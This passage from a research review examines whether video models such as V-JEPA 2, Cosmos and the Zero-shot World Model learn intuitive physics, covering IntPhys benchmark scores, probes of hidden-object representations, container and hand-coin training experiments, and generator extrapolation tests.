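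| Judge | First IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30 | 53.75 | 54.65 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22 | 57.51 | 56.40 |
| Cosmos, a video generator | 85.42 | 49.41 | 48.84 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.40 | 53.75 | 53.49 |
| People | – | 96.44 | 92.44 |

V-JEPA 2 is a later version trained on much more video. Its 57.51% is the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. On the main set of 506 pairs, a network that guessed would score between 45.6% and 54.4% in 19 runs out of 20, so V-JEPA 2 probably did detect some violations. The held-out set, which the researchers ran only once, has 172 pairs, few enough that guessing can easily give 56%. The people had the harder task of judging videos one at a time, although their score is based on a majority vote of three.

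Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested whether footage closer to an infant's experience would help. They trained a V-JEPA on SAYCam, a set of 472 hours of video from cameras on the heads of three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Each child had worn the camera for about two hours a week. The researchers compared this network with three existing ones on IntPhys 2:

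| Network | Training video | Unique hours | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Children's head cameras | 472 | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Large mixed collection | Over 1.73 million | 0.52 |
| VideoMAE | Children's head cameras | Up to 472 | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | Tutorials | 128 | 0.54 |

Garrido and colleagues trained the last network on a "week" of video. It scored slightly higher than a network trained on more than 13,000 times as many unique hours, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. V-JEPA 2 scored 52% here and 57.51% when Bordes and colleagues tested it, a gap as large as any in the table.

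Su and colleagues suggest from their results that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough for a network to learn intuitive physics. V-JEPA still failed this test when trained on head-camera footage. But the results can't show whether that footage is better or worse than tutorials, because all four networks scored too close to chance to compare. The first IntPhys would be a more useful test for the SAYCam network, since the 128-hour tutorial network passed it.

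The comparison with infants is also less exact than it seems. Su and colleagues point out that SAYCam contains much less than a child sees in its first years. It also leaves out what the child was doing with its hands and head. The 96% on IntPhys 2 came from people with a lifetime of experience, and nobody has reported how infants do on it.

### Whether the first score came from a narrow test

V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys must reflect some sensitivity, learned from natural video, to objects that vanish or change behind a screen. The model had never trained on the benchmark's videos, untrained networks failed the test, and the sets of four videos rule out a fixed preference for one outcome on this benchmark too.

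A better question is how far that sensitivity extends. The first IntPhys used plain scenes, a steady camera, and objects that were hidden only briefly and whose absence soon made a visible difference. IntPhys 2 changed the setting, camera, hiding time and variety of events all at once, so when a network fails on it, it is hard to say which change was responsible.

Camera movement is probably not the main cause, because the networks were also close to chance on the fixed-camera scenes, which Bordes and colleagues scored separately. Limited memory is a more likely cause. V-JEPA processes 16 frames at a time, so if an object stays hidden for several seconds, the researchers must either leave out the frames where it was visible or space the frames so far apart that its motion becomes jerky. A network that has learned to predict that a hidden object will reappear after one second could fail after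 five because none of its input frames show the object.

People did worse than V-JEPA on the first IntPhys, with errors of 12.5% to 30% on matched pairs, but were almost perfect on IntPhys 2. The methods of collecting answers differed, but the first test seems to have suited a network that compares pictures frame by frame better than it suited people, and its difficulty seems to have come more from crude graphics than from physics. V-JEPA's better score on that test is therefore not good evidence that the network understands objects as people do.

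A simulation by Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, identifies a more basic problem with prediction error. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. The researchers repeated this in 256 arrangements and measured the average prediction error of V-JEPA 2:

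| What lies below | What the ball does | Physically possible? | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Stops | Yes | Higher |
| Platform | Falls through | No | Lower |
| Opening | Stops in mid-air | No | Higher |
| Opening | Falls through | Yes | Lower |

The error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. Someone who had tested only the opening would have concluded that V-JEPA 2 had learned that objects need support. But with the platform, its error was lower when the ball passed through the solid surface than when it stopped there.

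This matches the lack of any gain on solidity in 2025, and it would produce a score near 50% on the sets of four in IntPhys 2. It doesn't explain away the earlier results on permanence, because the first IntPhys used the same safeguard for those. In another experiment, Hristov and colleagues replaced the frames of simulated clips from the Physion++ benchmark with copies of a single frame. V-JEPA 2's error generally went up, even though a still picture should be the easiest thing to predict. Prediction error can therefore be high for reasons unrelated to surprise in the ordinary sense.

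### Scores on IntPhys 2 in 2026

Progress on IntPhys 2 has been slow among models that did not train on it. The highest score published for such a model in 2026 appears to be 56.34%, from Shang and colleagues' PhiZero. PhiZero turns the changes in a video into a sequence of symbols, uses a language model to estimate how likely that sequence is, and picks the likelier video of each pair as the possible one. Its score is slightly below V-JEPA 2's best result of 2025, which Shang and colleagues left out of their comparison. The language models that Bordes and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind current ones. No one seems to have published results for the newest general models, so the slow progress may partly reflect which models have been tested.

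Higher figures come from probes trained on labelled IntPhys 2 scenes to tell possible videos from impossible ones. They answer a different question, because the labels teach the probe what to look for:

| Study | Best or typical result | Guessing gives |
|---|---|---|
| Hristov and colleagues | 57.9% of videos, from V-JEPA 2 | 50% |
| *The Invisible Hand of Physics* | Roughly 55% to 68% of videos, across several models | 50% |
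| Punzo and colleagues | 73.9% of whole scenes, from VideoMAE | 17% |

The first two studies used relatively direct measures. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that video generators did about as well as encoders such as V-JEPA 2. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard. They counted a scene as correct only if both of its physically possible videos ranked above both impossible ones, which has a one in six probability by chance. Their best result came from a probe that could combine information from different places and moments in the video. No network exceeded 51% with a linear probe.

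VideoMAE's success is unexpected, because its successor's prediction errors were hardly better than chance on the same benchmark. The networks may contain information about violations that doesn't show up in their prediction errors. But the probes were trained and tested on scenes from one benchmark, so some of what they learned may apply only to it. The surprise measure is also unreliable. On the first IntPhys, V-JEPA 2 scored 87.2% as the best of several runs and 84.2% under a fixed rule in *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026). That paper then examines what the network retains about a hidden object.

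### The Zero-shot World Model

A different training method has made much better use of children's recordings, though on different tests. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) present a network that learns from pairs of frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. It receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches in the second, and predicts the remaining patches. "Zero-shot" means the network performs new tasks without any examples of them.

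Suppose a child pushes a cup to the left. The first frame shows what the cup and the table look like. The few visible patches of the second frame don't show the objects in full, but a patch that contains part of the handle in its new place shows how far the cup has moved. To predict well, the network has to combine the appearance from the first frame with the motion from the second. In a test on 100 other videos, revealing 10% of the second frame removed about 90% of the prediction error.

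Because a few patches control the motion, researchers can question the trained network by changing them. They make a small change to the input, run the network with and without it, and compare the two predictions:

effect = prediction with the change − prediction without the change.

To find the outline of the cup, the researchers choose one patch on it and give the network an input as if that patch had moved. If the network has learned that the parts of a cup move together, the whole cup will shift in the prediction and the table will stay still. The pixels that shift therefore belong to the cup. To follow a point from one frame to the next, the researchers put a small mark on it in the first frame and find the mark in the predicted second frame. They also combine these steps, for example by using the motion of points to compute depth from two camera views.

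Aw and colleagues trained the network on 868 hours of BabyView, a collection of recordings from cameras worn by 34 children aged about five months to five years. That is about three months of experience at ten waking hours a day. On real videos in which points move and are sometimes covered, the network detected when a point was hidden or out of the frame about as well as specialised systems trained on labelled examples, even though it had learned without them. It was also competitive at following the visible points, but slightly behind the specialised systems on simulated videos.

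Here the network succeeds at one part of occlusion, working out that something visible in one picture is covered in another. It has at least part of each picture and doesn't have to keep track of where the covered object is. The answer "hidden" would still be right even if the object dropped out of the network's predictions once covered.

The physics test used scenes in which a hand moves one or two objects. It covered five situations: an object holding together as it moves, the hand moving the upper of two stacked objects, the hand moving the lower one, a pushed object pushing another, and a push that leaves a separate object in place. The network received the first frame, the hand's final position and some border patches showing that the camera had not moved. It scored close to 100% in almost all categories, as did V-JEPA 2 with its usual training, but a V-JEPA 2 trained only on BabyView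 did not.

The pass mark was low, since a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the first frame was. Moving the right object roughly the right way may be enough. Aw and colleagues also state that the test does not cover object permanence, because that would require memory over several frames. The current network could not pass a test with a long occlusion. Its only input is two frames, and if a ball is behind a screen in both, neither contains any trace of it. The CoinRun agent had the same problem when it flew into a buzzsaw that an enemy had briefly covered.

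### One child against many

Aw and colleagues then trained the network on 132 hours of recordings from a single child, made when the child was between 9 and 30 months old. This is almost the same length as the "week" of tutorials. On most tasks, the network did about as well as when it was trained on all 868 hours from 34 children.

One child's recordings have fewer hours than the full collection and less variety in homes, people and objects. To separate these effects, the researchers also trained a network on a random 132 hours from the whole collection. This sample is as short as the single child's recordings but much more varied, so if its network did better than the single child's, the cause would be variety, and if it did worse than the network trained on the full collection, the cause would be the smaller amount of video. The single child's network was already close to the full one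 on most tasks, so there was little loss for either cause to explain. For these short-range abilities, one family's surroundings seem to contain nearly all the variety that the network needs.

Another version saw the single child's recordings only once, roughly in the order the child had lived through them. The researchers shuffled clips only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day. The results were again similar. This is much stronger evidence of learning from little video than V-JEPA's results, because the model viewed only 132 hours in total, not 26 years. But V-JEPA's 128 hours were enough for tests with hidden objects, and nobody has given the Zero-shot World Model such a test.

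The training method contributed to the efficiency. The network did substantially worse when Aw and colleagues masked both frames equally, hiding either 45% or 90% of each. They also tested both training methods with two ways of reading out the answers. Uneven masking, combined with a readout that deliberately changes the input, did best on all three tasks they compared. With a more ordinary readout, which matches similar features between frames, the same trained network was only about as good as other general video models.

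The network learned to make predictions from 132 hours of the child's recordings, but the readout also uses knowledge that did not come from them. The readout's designers decided that pixels that move together should count as one object and wrote a procedure to find them. The researchers accept this and suggest that evolution might give infants similar procedures, while experience supplies the content. PLATO's designers put knowledge of objects into the input, whereas here it enters when the researchers query the network. This is a smaller contribution than in PLATO, since nobody labelled objects in the training video.

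Aw and colleagues list training on more frames and testing object permanence as next steps. Longer predictions will be difficult for a network of this kind because it predicts one value for each pixel, which blurs the picture when several outcomes are possible. If a ball behind a screen could come out on either side, the network would predict a faint smear on both. V-JEPA avoids some of this blurring by predicting representations instead of pixels, since its encoder can leave unpredictable details out of them. To find out which approach learns object permanence from less video, researchers would have to train both on the same child's recordings for the same number of passes, and give both a memory long enough to cover the time the object is hidden.

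## Reading whether a hidden object is still represented: probes inside video models

Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar tested V-JEPA 2 on films of magic tricks. At the moments that viewers had rated as surprising, the network's prediction error was no more informative than the amount of movement in the picture. For *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, they therefore looked directly at what the predictor fills in where a hidden object should be.

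### Two versions of one scene

The test scenes are simple animations in which a ball rolls along a row at constant speed while up to four rectangles drift above it. Halfway through, each scene splits into two versions that are identical pixel for pixel, except that the ball keeps rolling in one and vanishes in the other.

Starting at the split, the researchers remove the band along which the ball travels, so the encoder's input is the same for both versions. The predictor then infers representations for the missing patches. For comparison, the researchers run the encoder on each complete version, which gives one reference for "present" and one for "absent". They check which reference the prediction is nearer to around the ball's expected position. They do this for every slot of two frames, or 0.27 seconds, in 60 scenes with different ball sizes, backgrounds and numbers of rectangles. They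 call the share of scenes where the prediction is nearer to "present" the predictor's belief. This is a proportion of scenes, not a probability that the network computes.

A second measure records how far the prediction leans to one side:

e = (distance from prediction to "absent" − distance from prediction to "present") / distance between "absent" and "present".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prediction is 30 units from "absent" and 29 from "present", and that the two references are 20 units apart. Then e is 1/20, or 0.05. The scene counts as "present", although the prediction is far from both references.

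A predictor might be biased towards "present" for reasons unrelated to the ball. In one control, the same band is missing but no ball ever appears, so a sound test should give "absent". Other scenes use an opaque box that closes over the ball, moves or stays still, and opens after 0.5 to 2.9 seconds. In one of the two controls for these scenes, the box never contained a ball. In the other, the exit control, a ball leaves the frame just as the box closes. A predictor that predicts a ball in the box whenever one has appeared in the scene would pass the first control and fail the second.

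### What V-JEPA 2 keeps

The table gives the percentage of scenes read as "present" for ViT-H, the middle of V-JEPA 2's three released sizes. The "copy" rows give the score a program would get by copying the encoder's representation of the last view before the ball disappeared.

| Scene | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Moving ball, never shown | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
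| Moving ball, copy of last view | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 | 8 |
| Stationary ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 25 |
| Stationary ball, never shown | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Stationary ball, copy of last view | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 | 100 |

The hidden moving ball remained detectable for one slot. Even that result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe also classified a ball as "present" in 30% of control scenes without one. A stationary ball, whose new position does not have to be estimated, remained detectable after one second in about half the scenes. In both cases, the predictor soon retained less information about the ball than a copy of the last view would. The ball's size did not affect how quickly ViT-H lost it, and the smaller and larger versions of V-JEPA 2 lost a moving ball about as fast.

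The drop from 92% to 0% makes the change look more complete than it is. Over the same interval, the average of e moved only from +0.014 to −0.030, while the control without a ball stood at −0.094. To measure what was left, Xie and Alanwar projected the predictions onto the line between the two references:

α = (prediction − absent) · (present − absent) / |present − absent|².

α is 0 at the "absent" reference and 1 at "present". After half a second, it was 0.43 for the moving ball, 0.14 for the control and 0.87 for the copy. After subtracting the control, the predictor kept about 40% of the trace that copying would have left, and some of it remained three seconds after the ball disappeared. A ball that had left the frame produced barely more than the control, so the trace is specific to the hidden ball at its expected position.

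Whether a weak trace counts as object permanence depends partly on the definition. The researchers give more weight to the nearest-reference test because a program that used the predictor's output would mostly find an empty row. When the outcome is uncertain, a predictor may also output something between the two references, so the trace could be a weak memory of the object or a compromise between the two possibilities.

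The one clear exception was ViT-H in a version of the test closer to V-JEPA 2's training. The training hides about 90% of each clip, whereas the original test leaves most of the frame visible. In the new version, the researchers hid one block in every frame, as the training does, and a random 90% of everything else except the ball's approach to the block, which stayed in full view for about two seconds. ViT-H kept the moving ball in at least 87% of scenes for 1.1 seconds, before the figure dropped to 27%. The other two sizes still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

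So ViT-H can carry a moving ball forward, but seems not to when it can fill the gap from plenty of visible surroundings. A further test fits this explanation. The researchers left the last four frames of the band visible, with the ball in them, which should have been enough to infer the ball throughout the gap. Only the slot next to those frames changed, from 0% to 15%. It is less clear why the predictor relies so much on its immediate surroundings. Masks that cover the same place in every frame may encourage it, since the network can often infer a hidden patch from its neighbours at the same instant. But predictors given extra training on animations with this same kind of mask kept a moving ball for 1.6 seconds, so the masks alone cannot be the cause.

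All these figures come from one family of networks, tested on scenes from one renderer with one path, one speed and very plain objects. They do not cover V-JEPA 2.1 or the version of V-JEPA 2 that Meta trained to plan robots' actions. *Tracking Through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* (Van Hoorick, 2023) provides annotated real footage of objects in containers, including moving and nested containers. Xie and Alanwar have not run their test on this footage, and a matched pair would be hard to film because the two versions must be identical everywhere except behind the cover.

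### Information that the predictor does not use

The encoder picks up the ball, so the predictor must lose it for some other reason. A linear probe on the encoder's output detects a visible ball with 100% accuracy, even when its radius is only four pixels. The closed box is a better test because the ball is hidden. Once the box was closed, a probe could tell from the patches showing its outside whether there was a ball inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes all 32 frames together, so its representation of the closed box can draw on the frames in which the ball went in. The result does not show that the encoder could keep the information beyond those 32 frames.

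The predictor works from the same frames. Yet when a moving box opened after half a second, its output was nearer to "present" in only 5% of scenes. This could have been a fault of the nearest-reference test, so the researchers also read the predictor's output in two other ways:

| Reading of the predictor's output when the box opens after 0.53 s | Result |
|---|---|
| Nearer to the "present" reference | 5% of scenes |
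| Probe for the ball that was trained on the encoder | Finds the ball in 2% of scenes |
| New probe trained on the predictor's output to tell these scenes from a control | 100% accuracy |

The last row shows that the predictor's output depends on whether a ball went into the box. But the difference doesn't match how the encoder represents a ball at that location. In the handwritten-digit network, a newly trained probe could similarly read groupings that had no abstract form.

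V-JEPA's training doesn't require the predictor to use all the information it receives. Training reduces the average error over many hidden patches, and a small ball accounts for few of them. The encoder may hold a fact because it helps with some other prediction. The fact may also be left over from earlier processing, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls "leftover" information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property from language networks' activations well above chance, even when that property was random noise irrelevant to the task.

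A much smaller network shows how such a gap can arise. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one still open. A probe could estimate the number of open brackets from the network's activity, and on harder versions of the task its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true number. Removing the part of the activity that this probe used did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link.

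However, other interventions by Sharma and colleagues showed that the same information helps to set up that attention link, so whether a network "uses" a fact can depend on where the experimenter removes it. For V-JEPA 2, the evidence is that the ball is missing from the output. Xie and Alanwar did not trace where in the predictor information about the box's contents is lost.

### Three thousand steps on containers

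The predictor needed little training to predict a ball in the box. Xie and Alanwar left the encoder unchanged and trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on new animations. Each showed a ball entering a box, missing it or leaving the frame, or showed no ball. For most of the training, the mask covered the inside of the box after the box opened, so the predictor had to infer what was there.

At 12 clips per step, this amounts to about 36,000 clips, or 43 hours of video. The program generated the clips during training, with random colours, sizes and backgrounds, so the predictor did not go through a fixed set repeatedly. By the usual measures, that is many distinct episodes, but they cover only four kinds of scenario. The predictor had already learned from a very large collection of ordinary video.

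Before this training, ViT-H's output indicated a ball in the opened box in at most 17% of scenes. Afterwards it did so in 100% of scenes, whether the box moved or stayed still, and for every hiding time up to 2.9 seconds. The controls stayed at 2% or below. With natural video behind the animated box, the figure was 97% after half a second of hiding and 85% after 2.9 seconds.

The controls rule out two simple shortcuts, "boxes contain balls" and "if there was a ball, it is now in the box". The model's prediction depends on what happened to the ball. But training included balls that missed the box or left the frame, as well as scenes with no ball, so the controls are new examples of familiar scenarios. The natural backgrounds are the only real departure from the training data, and they don't change the box or the ball. No test used a cup or a drawer, removed the ball before the box opened,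 or swapped two boxes.

Xie and Alanwar describe what the predictor learned as a prior, an expectation applied to the scene, based on how its output changed with contrary evidence. They repeated the hidden-band test but showed the band empty in the last four frames. The container-trained predictor still indicated a ball in 65% to 100% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. A predictor trained on natural video, with masks that began partway through a clip, indicated one in only 5% of scenes after 0.8 seconds.

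This result is less of a problem than it seems, because an observer who finds the row empty at the end knows that the ball has gone but not when it went, and could reasonably still judge that it was there early in the gap. The test also used the open row, so it does not show what the predictor would do if the box turned out to be empty. A predictor trained on real hands, described below, gives clearer evidence of a fixed expectation, because it indicated a ball in at least 80% of scenes throughout the gap, up to the frames that showed the row empty.

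Another control casts doubt on the test. The researchers trained the predictor on animations in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame, so that only the background persisted. It still kept a hidden stationary ball in 88% to 100% of scenes. A predictor can therefore pass the stationary-ball test on this renderer without training on lasting objects. It may have become better at reproducing these particular graphics, or learned to copy what was last visible.

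The container result is firmer, because training produced it only when masks covered opened boxes. The predictor has learned that a ball which went into a box will be there when the box opens. This rule covers only one kind of event, but it applies across colours, sizes, backgrounds and delays. It should also work for containers that look and move differently from those in training before we call it an abstraction of containment.

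### A better benchmark score without the belief

The container training also raised ViT-H's score on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether learning about hidden balls had made the network better at intuitive physics, Xie and Alanwar trained predictors on the same kind of animation without ever masking the inside of an opened box. In one variant nothing moved, and in another everything jumped about. The second IntPhys column is scored differently, using the lowest prediction error over several context lengths.

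| Extra training for ViT-H | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, lowest error | Moving ball kept after 1.07 s | Ball in a box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% | 0–17% |
| With masks over opened boxes | 93.3% | 91.4% | – | 100% |
| Without those masks | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% | 0–30% |
| Without those masks, nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% | 0–30% |
| Without those masks, everything jumps | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% | 0–30% |

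The score rose just as much without the expectation about boxes. Under the first scoring rule, a predictor trained on scenes where nothing moves did as well as one trained on moving objects, though it lost track of a hidden moving ball far more often. Training on objects that jump about raised the score by 4.5 points, so nearly half the gain may come from familiarity with simple animations. It is uncertain why that training did worse than the others, but Xie and Alanwar suggest that a network trained on constant jumps may respond less to an impossible one.

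The weak trace may be enough to explain the original 84.2%, even though the network loses a moving ball within 0.3 seconds, because the test compares matched videos and needs only a small difference in error between them.

After further training on natural video and a few container scenes, one smaller network represented balls as staying in their boxes in every test scene. Its IntPhys score fell from 61.4% to 53.1% under the first rule and rose from 45.0% to 63.1% under the second. On the harder IntPhys 2, the container-trained predictor scored between 51% and 54%, about the same as the original.

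The results may depend on the scoring rule partly because of a fault in this particular implementation. It gives the original ViT-H 70.0% under the second rule, far below the scores other researchers have published for V-JEPA models. The comparison between training with and without masks over opened boxes comes out much the same under both rules, so it doesn't depend on whether the implementation is at fault.

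### The coin in the closed hand

Videos of real hands exposed a shortcut that the box animations had not. Xie and Alanwar recorded people's hands opening and closing and digitally placed a coin on the open palm. In the first training set, either the coin was in the hand both when it closed and when it reopened, or there was never a coin. Both cases fit the rule "the coin is where it was when the hand closed", but they also fit the shortcut "a hand that has held a coin will reveal a coin".

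The discriminating test uses clips in which somebody takes the coin from the palm 0.8 seconds before the hand closes. The predictor trained on two possibilities indicated a coin in all of these clips, but in only 75% of the clips where the coin was in the hand.

Part of the problem lay in the encoder. With the palm open, a probe could detect the coin with 75% to 89% accuracy, but once the hand had closed, accuracy fell to between 56% and 59%, not far above chance. Unlike the rigid box, a closed hand left too little information for the predictor to use. The researchers therefore trained the encoder as well, and added the removed coin as a third possibility. The table shows how often each version indicated a coin in recordings kept out of training:

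| Training | Coin in hand | Coin removed | Never a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor only, two possibilities | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Encoder too, two possibilities | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Encoder too, three possibilities | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| The same, with container animations | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Adding the third possibility mostly removed the shortcut, which training the encoder had not done. Displacing the coins in CoinRun had a similar effect, but the share of changed examples was larger here, with a quarter of the coin clips showing a removal. It is hard to say how much the container animations added, because only three of the held-out recordings had a version with a removed coin. The difference between 33% and 0% seems to come from a single recording.

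The final recipe used 908 real hand closings. Coin clips made up 35% of 64,000 presentations, so each closing appeared about 25 times on average, with different coins, magnifications and outcomes. The network again separated all three cases in kitchen recordings of two people whose videos the researchers had kept out of training, but there were only four closings, two of them with a removed coin. The separation was much weaker on magicians' hands. Two versions of the network each indicated a coin in 56% of the clips where there was one, about 40% after a removal, and 26% where there had never been one.

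Even the successful network may have learned only to check whether the coin was visible just before the hand closed. That rule works for these clips but would fail if the coin slipped out between the fingers or passed unseen to the other hand. The training also hurt performance on IntPhys, where the two versions of this network scored 27.2% and 30.6%, well below chance.

### Physics inside other video networks

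The test can be adapted to networks with different designs. VideoMAE, which reconstructs missing pixels, continued to represent only the largest ball, and for just 0.3 seconds. Cosmos predicts each piece of a video from the pieces before it, so Xie and Alanwar compared the probabilities it assigned to a ball and to an empty space when the box opened. With a stationary box, the ball's probability relative to empty space was higher than in the exit control in 97% of scenes after one second and 87% after two. With a moving box, the figures were 53% and 23%.

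The exit control showed that Cosmos had come to predict a ball somewhere in the scene, and the box was a plausible place for it. Without that control, comparing the moving box only with a box that had never held a ball would have suggested that Cosmos still represented the hidden ball in at least 90% of scenes.

Several other studies from 2026 have found a good deal of physical information inside video networks. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained probes on every layer of the V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 encoders to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose sharply from near chance to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. An object's direction of motion became readable at about the same depth, while its speed was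 readable earlier.

The network represented the direction of motion and whether an event is possible in almost entirely separate parts of its activity, whereas a physics simulator would use the first to judge the second. Direction was also spread over dozens of dimensions. Changing one of them left the direction that a probe read more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing all of them together brought it to within half a degree. Experimenters may have the same difficulty finding a single variable to adjust for "a wall blocks the view".

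Joseph and colleagues also suppressed attention between neighbouring patches in the layers where this information appears. The version that most affected IntPhys lowered the probe's accuracy there from 78.3% to 51.9%, but lowered accuracy at classifying photographs only from 33.7% to 30.3%. This shows that the network builds the information through local comparisons. The study measured how well a probe could read the information and did not examine the predictor, so it doesn't establish whether the predictor uses it.

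Video generators contain similar information. They produce a clip by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues ran this process backwards from real videos and probed the generators' activity along the way. A linear probe on the generator WAN correctly classified an average of 81.27% of single videos across IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.36% for the smallest V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the generators receive as input classified only 50% correctly, so the generators must compute this information themselves.

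Punzo and colleagues found that the generator did worse than the encoders with their most flexible probe, which seems to contradict this. But when they used linear probes, as Esmati and colleagues did, the generator came second out of six networks on IntPhys 2 and first on their other benchmark. The disagreement may therefore be more about how easily a probe can extract the information than about how much of it there is. In both studies, probes worked best at intermediate to late depth.

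Esmati and colleagues then added noise to each of WAN's 30 blocks in turn while it generated videos. Physical plausibility, as measured by the probes, fell most when the noise was in blocks 3 to 5, although the probes had detected plausibility best at block 22. This suggests that the blocks where plausibility is easiest to detect are not the ones that affect it most, but noise in an early block also disturbs every later block, whatever the early block represents.

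Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested the videos that generators produce instead of their internal activity. They asked for scenes in which something happens while the camera is turned away, and the camera then turns back. For instance, if a cat was about to jump onto a bed when the camera turned away, it should be on the bed when the camera turns back. Across 9,600 videos from 23 generators, objects tended to return in the state they were in when the camera turned away. Only 2,073 of the videos showed an object disappearing and returning clearly enough to judge. Enlarging one generator from 1.3 to 14 billion weights lowered its score for the returning object's state from 0.66 to 0.62.

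Xie and Alanwar saw similar freezing inside V-JEPA 2 after they trained its predictor on natural video with masks that began partway through each clip. The predictor now kept representing a hidden moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but usually in the wrong place. After 0.8 seconds, in 77% of scenes its output was closest to a ball that had stopped where it was last visible, and in 18% it was closest to one that had kept moving.

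The two sets of results do not fully match. The generators did better when an object moved to a new location than when it changed in place, for example by folding, whereas the original V-JEPA 2 had more trouble with moving objects. The generators also received a written description of the event, which V-JEPA 2 did not. In addition, the generators' scores depend on another AI model's answers to questions about each video. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such a model can judge whether a returning object looks natural but cannot verify where it should have gone. Lu and colleagues compared the model's judgments of the returning object's state with people's, and found that the model and people ranked the videos in opposite order in only 8 of 136 pairs. This agreement is reassuring about the model, but people watching a generated video do not know where the object should have gone either.

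## More scenes or more kinds of scene: video generators and physical rules

Measuring the error in a generated video requires knowing what should have happened in it. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) therefore trained video generators on simulated two-dimensional worlds, where the simulator computes the correct continuation of every scene. Only the part that compresses the video had trained on anything else, so the generators learned all their physics from these simulations, and the researchers knew exactly which cases were new to the generators.

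### Inside and outside the training range

The first three worlds are very simple. In one, a ball moves sideways at constant speed. In another, two balls collide and bounce apart without losing energy. In the third, a ball with some sideways speed falls under gravity. The generator receives the first three frames of a 32-frame clip, enough to work out how fast each ball is moving, and produces the rest. A program then locates the balls from their coloured pixels and calculates

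error = average of |velocity in the generated video − true velocity|

over all balls and frames. Applied to the simulator's own videos of a ball at constant speed, this gives 0.010, so no generator can be expected to do better.

During training, the balls had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds from 1 to 4 units per second. One test used new values within these ranges. The other used smaller or larger balls, speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, or both.

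Within the training range, more data and larger networks reduced the error. For the ball at constant speed, it fell from 0.022 for the smallest network with 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a network 14 times as large with 3 million. Outside the range, this larger network's error was 0.427. A medium-sized network's error outside the range showed no clear trend as data increased. It was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. In all three worlds, errors outside the range were at least about ten times as large as those inside it.

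Earlier training on internet video did not help either. Kang and colleagues further trained Stable Video Diffusion, an existing generator, on the constant-speed videos, and its error was 0.051 inside the range and 0.908 outside. Giving a generator the starting positions and speeds as numbers or words, in addition to the frames, increased its errors outside the range.

The researchers increased the number of examples in this experiment but not the range of speeds, so the results don't show whether greater variety would have led to extrapolation, as it did for the regression networks trained on wide caps.

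### New combinations of familiar objects

A fourth world tested variety more directly. Each scene contains a red ball and four other objects, chosen from eight types such as jars, bars and standing sticks, which fall and knock into one another. There are 70 ways to choose four types out of eight, and Kang and colleagues call each choice a template. They trained generators on 6, 30 or 60 templates and kept 10 others for testing. Ten people then judged, on first impression, whether each generated video obeyed the laws of physics:

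| Network | Templates | Training videos | Judged abnormal, familiar templates | Judged abnormal, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| Large | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| Large | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| Medium | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

Even the six-template set included every pair of object types, so seeing each pair together was not enough. Too little training can't explain the 67% either, because all the networks trained on 256 million presentations, about 430 passes through the smallest set and 43 through the largest.

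Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the volume of data. That may be right, but each template came with 100,000 videos, so the number of videos grew with the number of templates. They could have separated the two effects by spreading the same 0.6 million videos over 60 templates, with 10,000 each.

Each new template also differed from at least seven training templates in only one object type. Replacing one of a template's four object types with one of the four it lacks gives 16 other templates, and at most nine of those could be missing from the 60 used in training. A judge going by first impressions may also accept a video in which the ball bounces plausibly to the wrong place.

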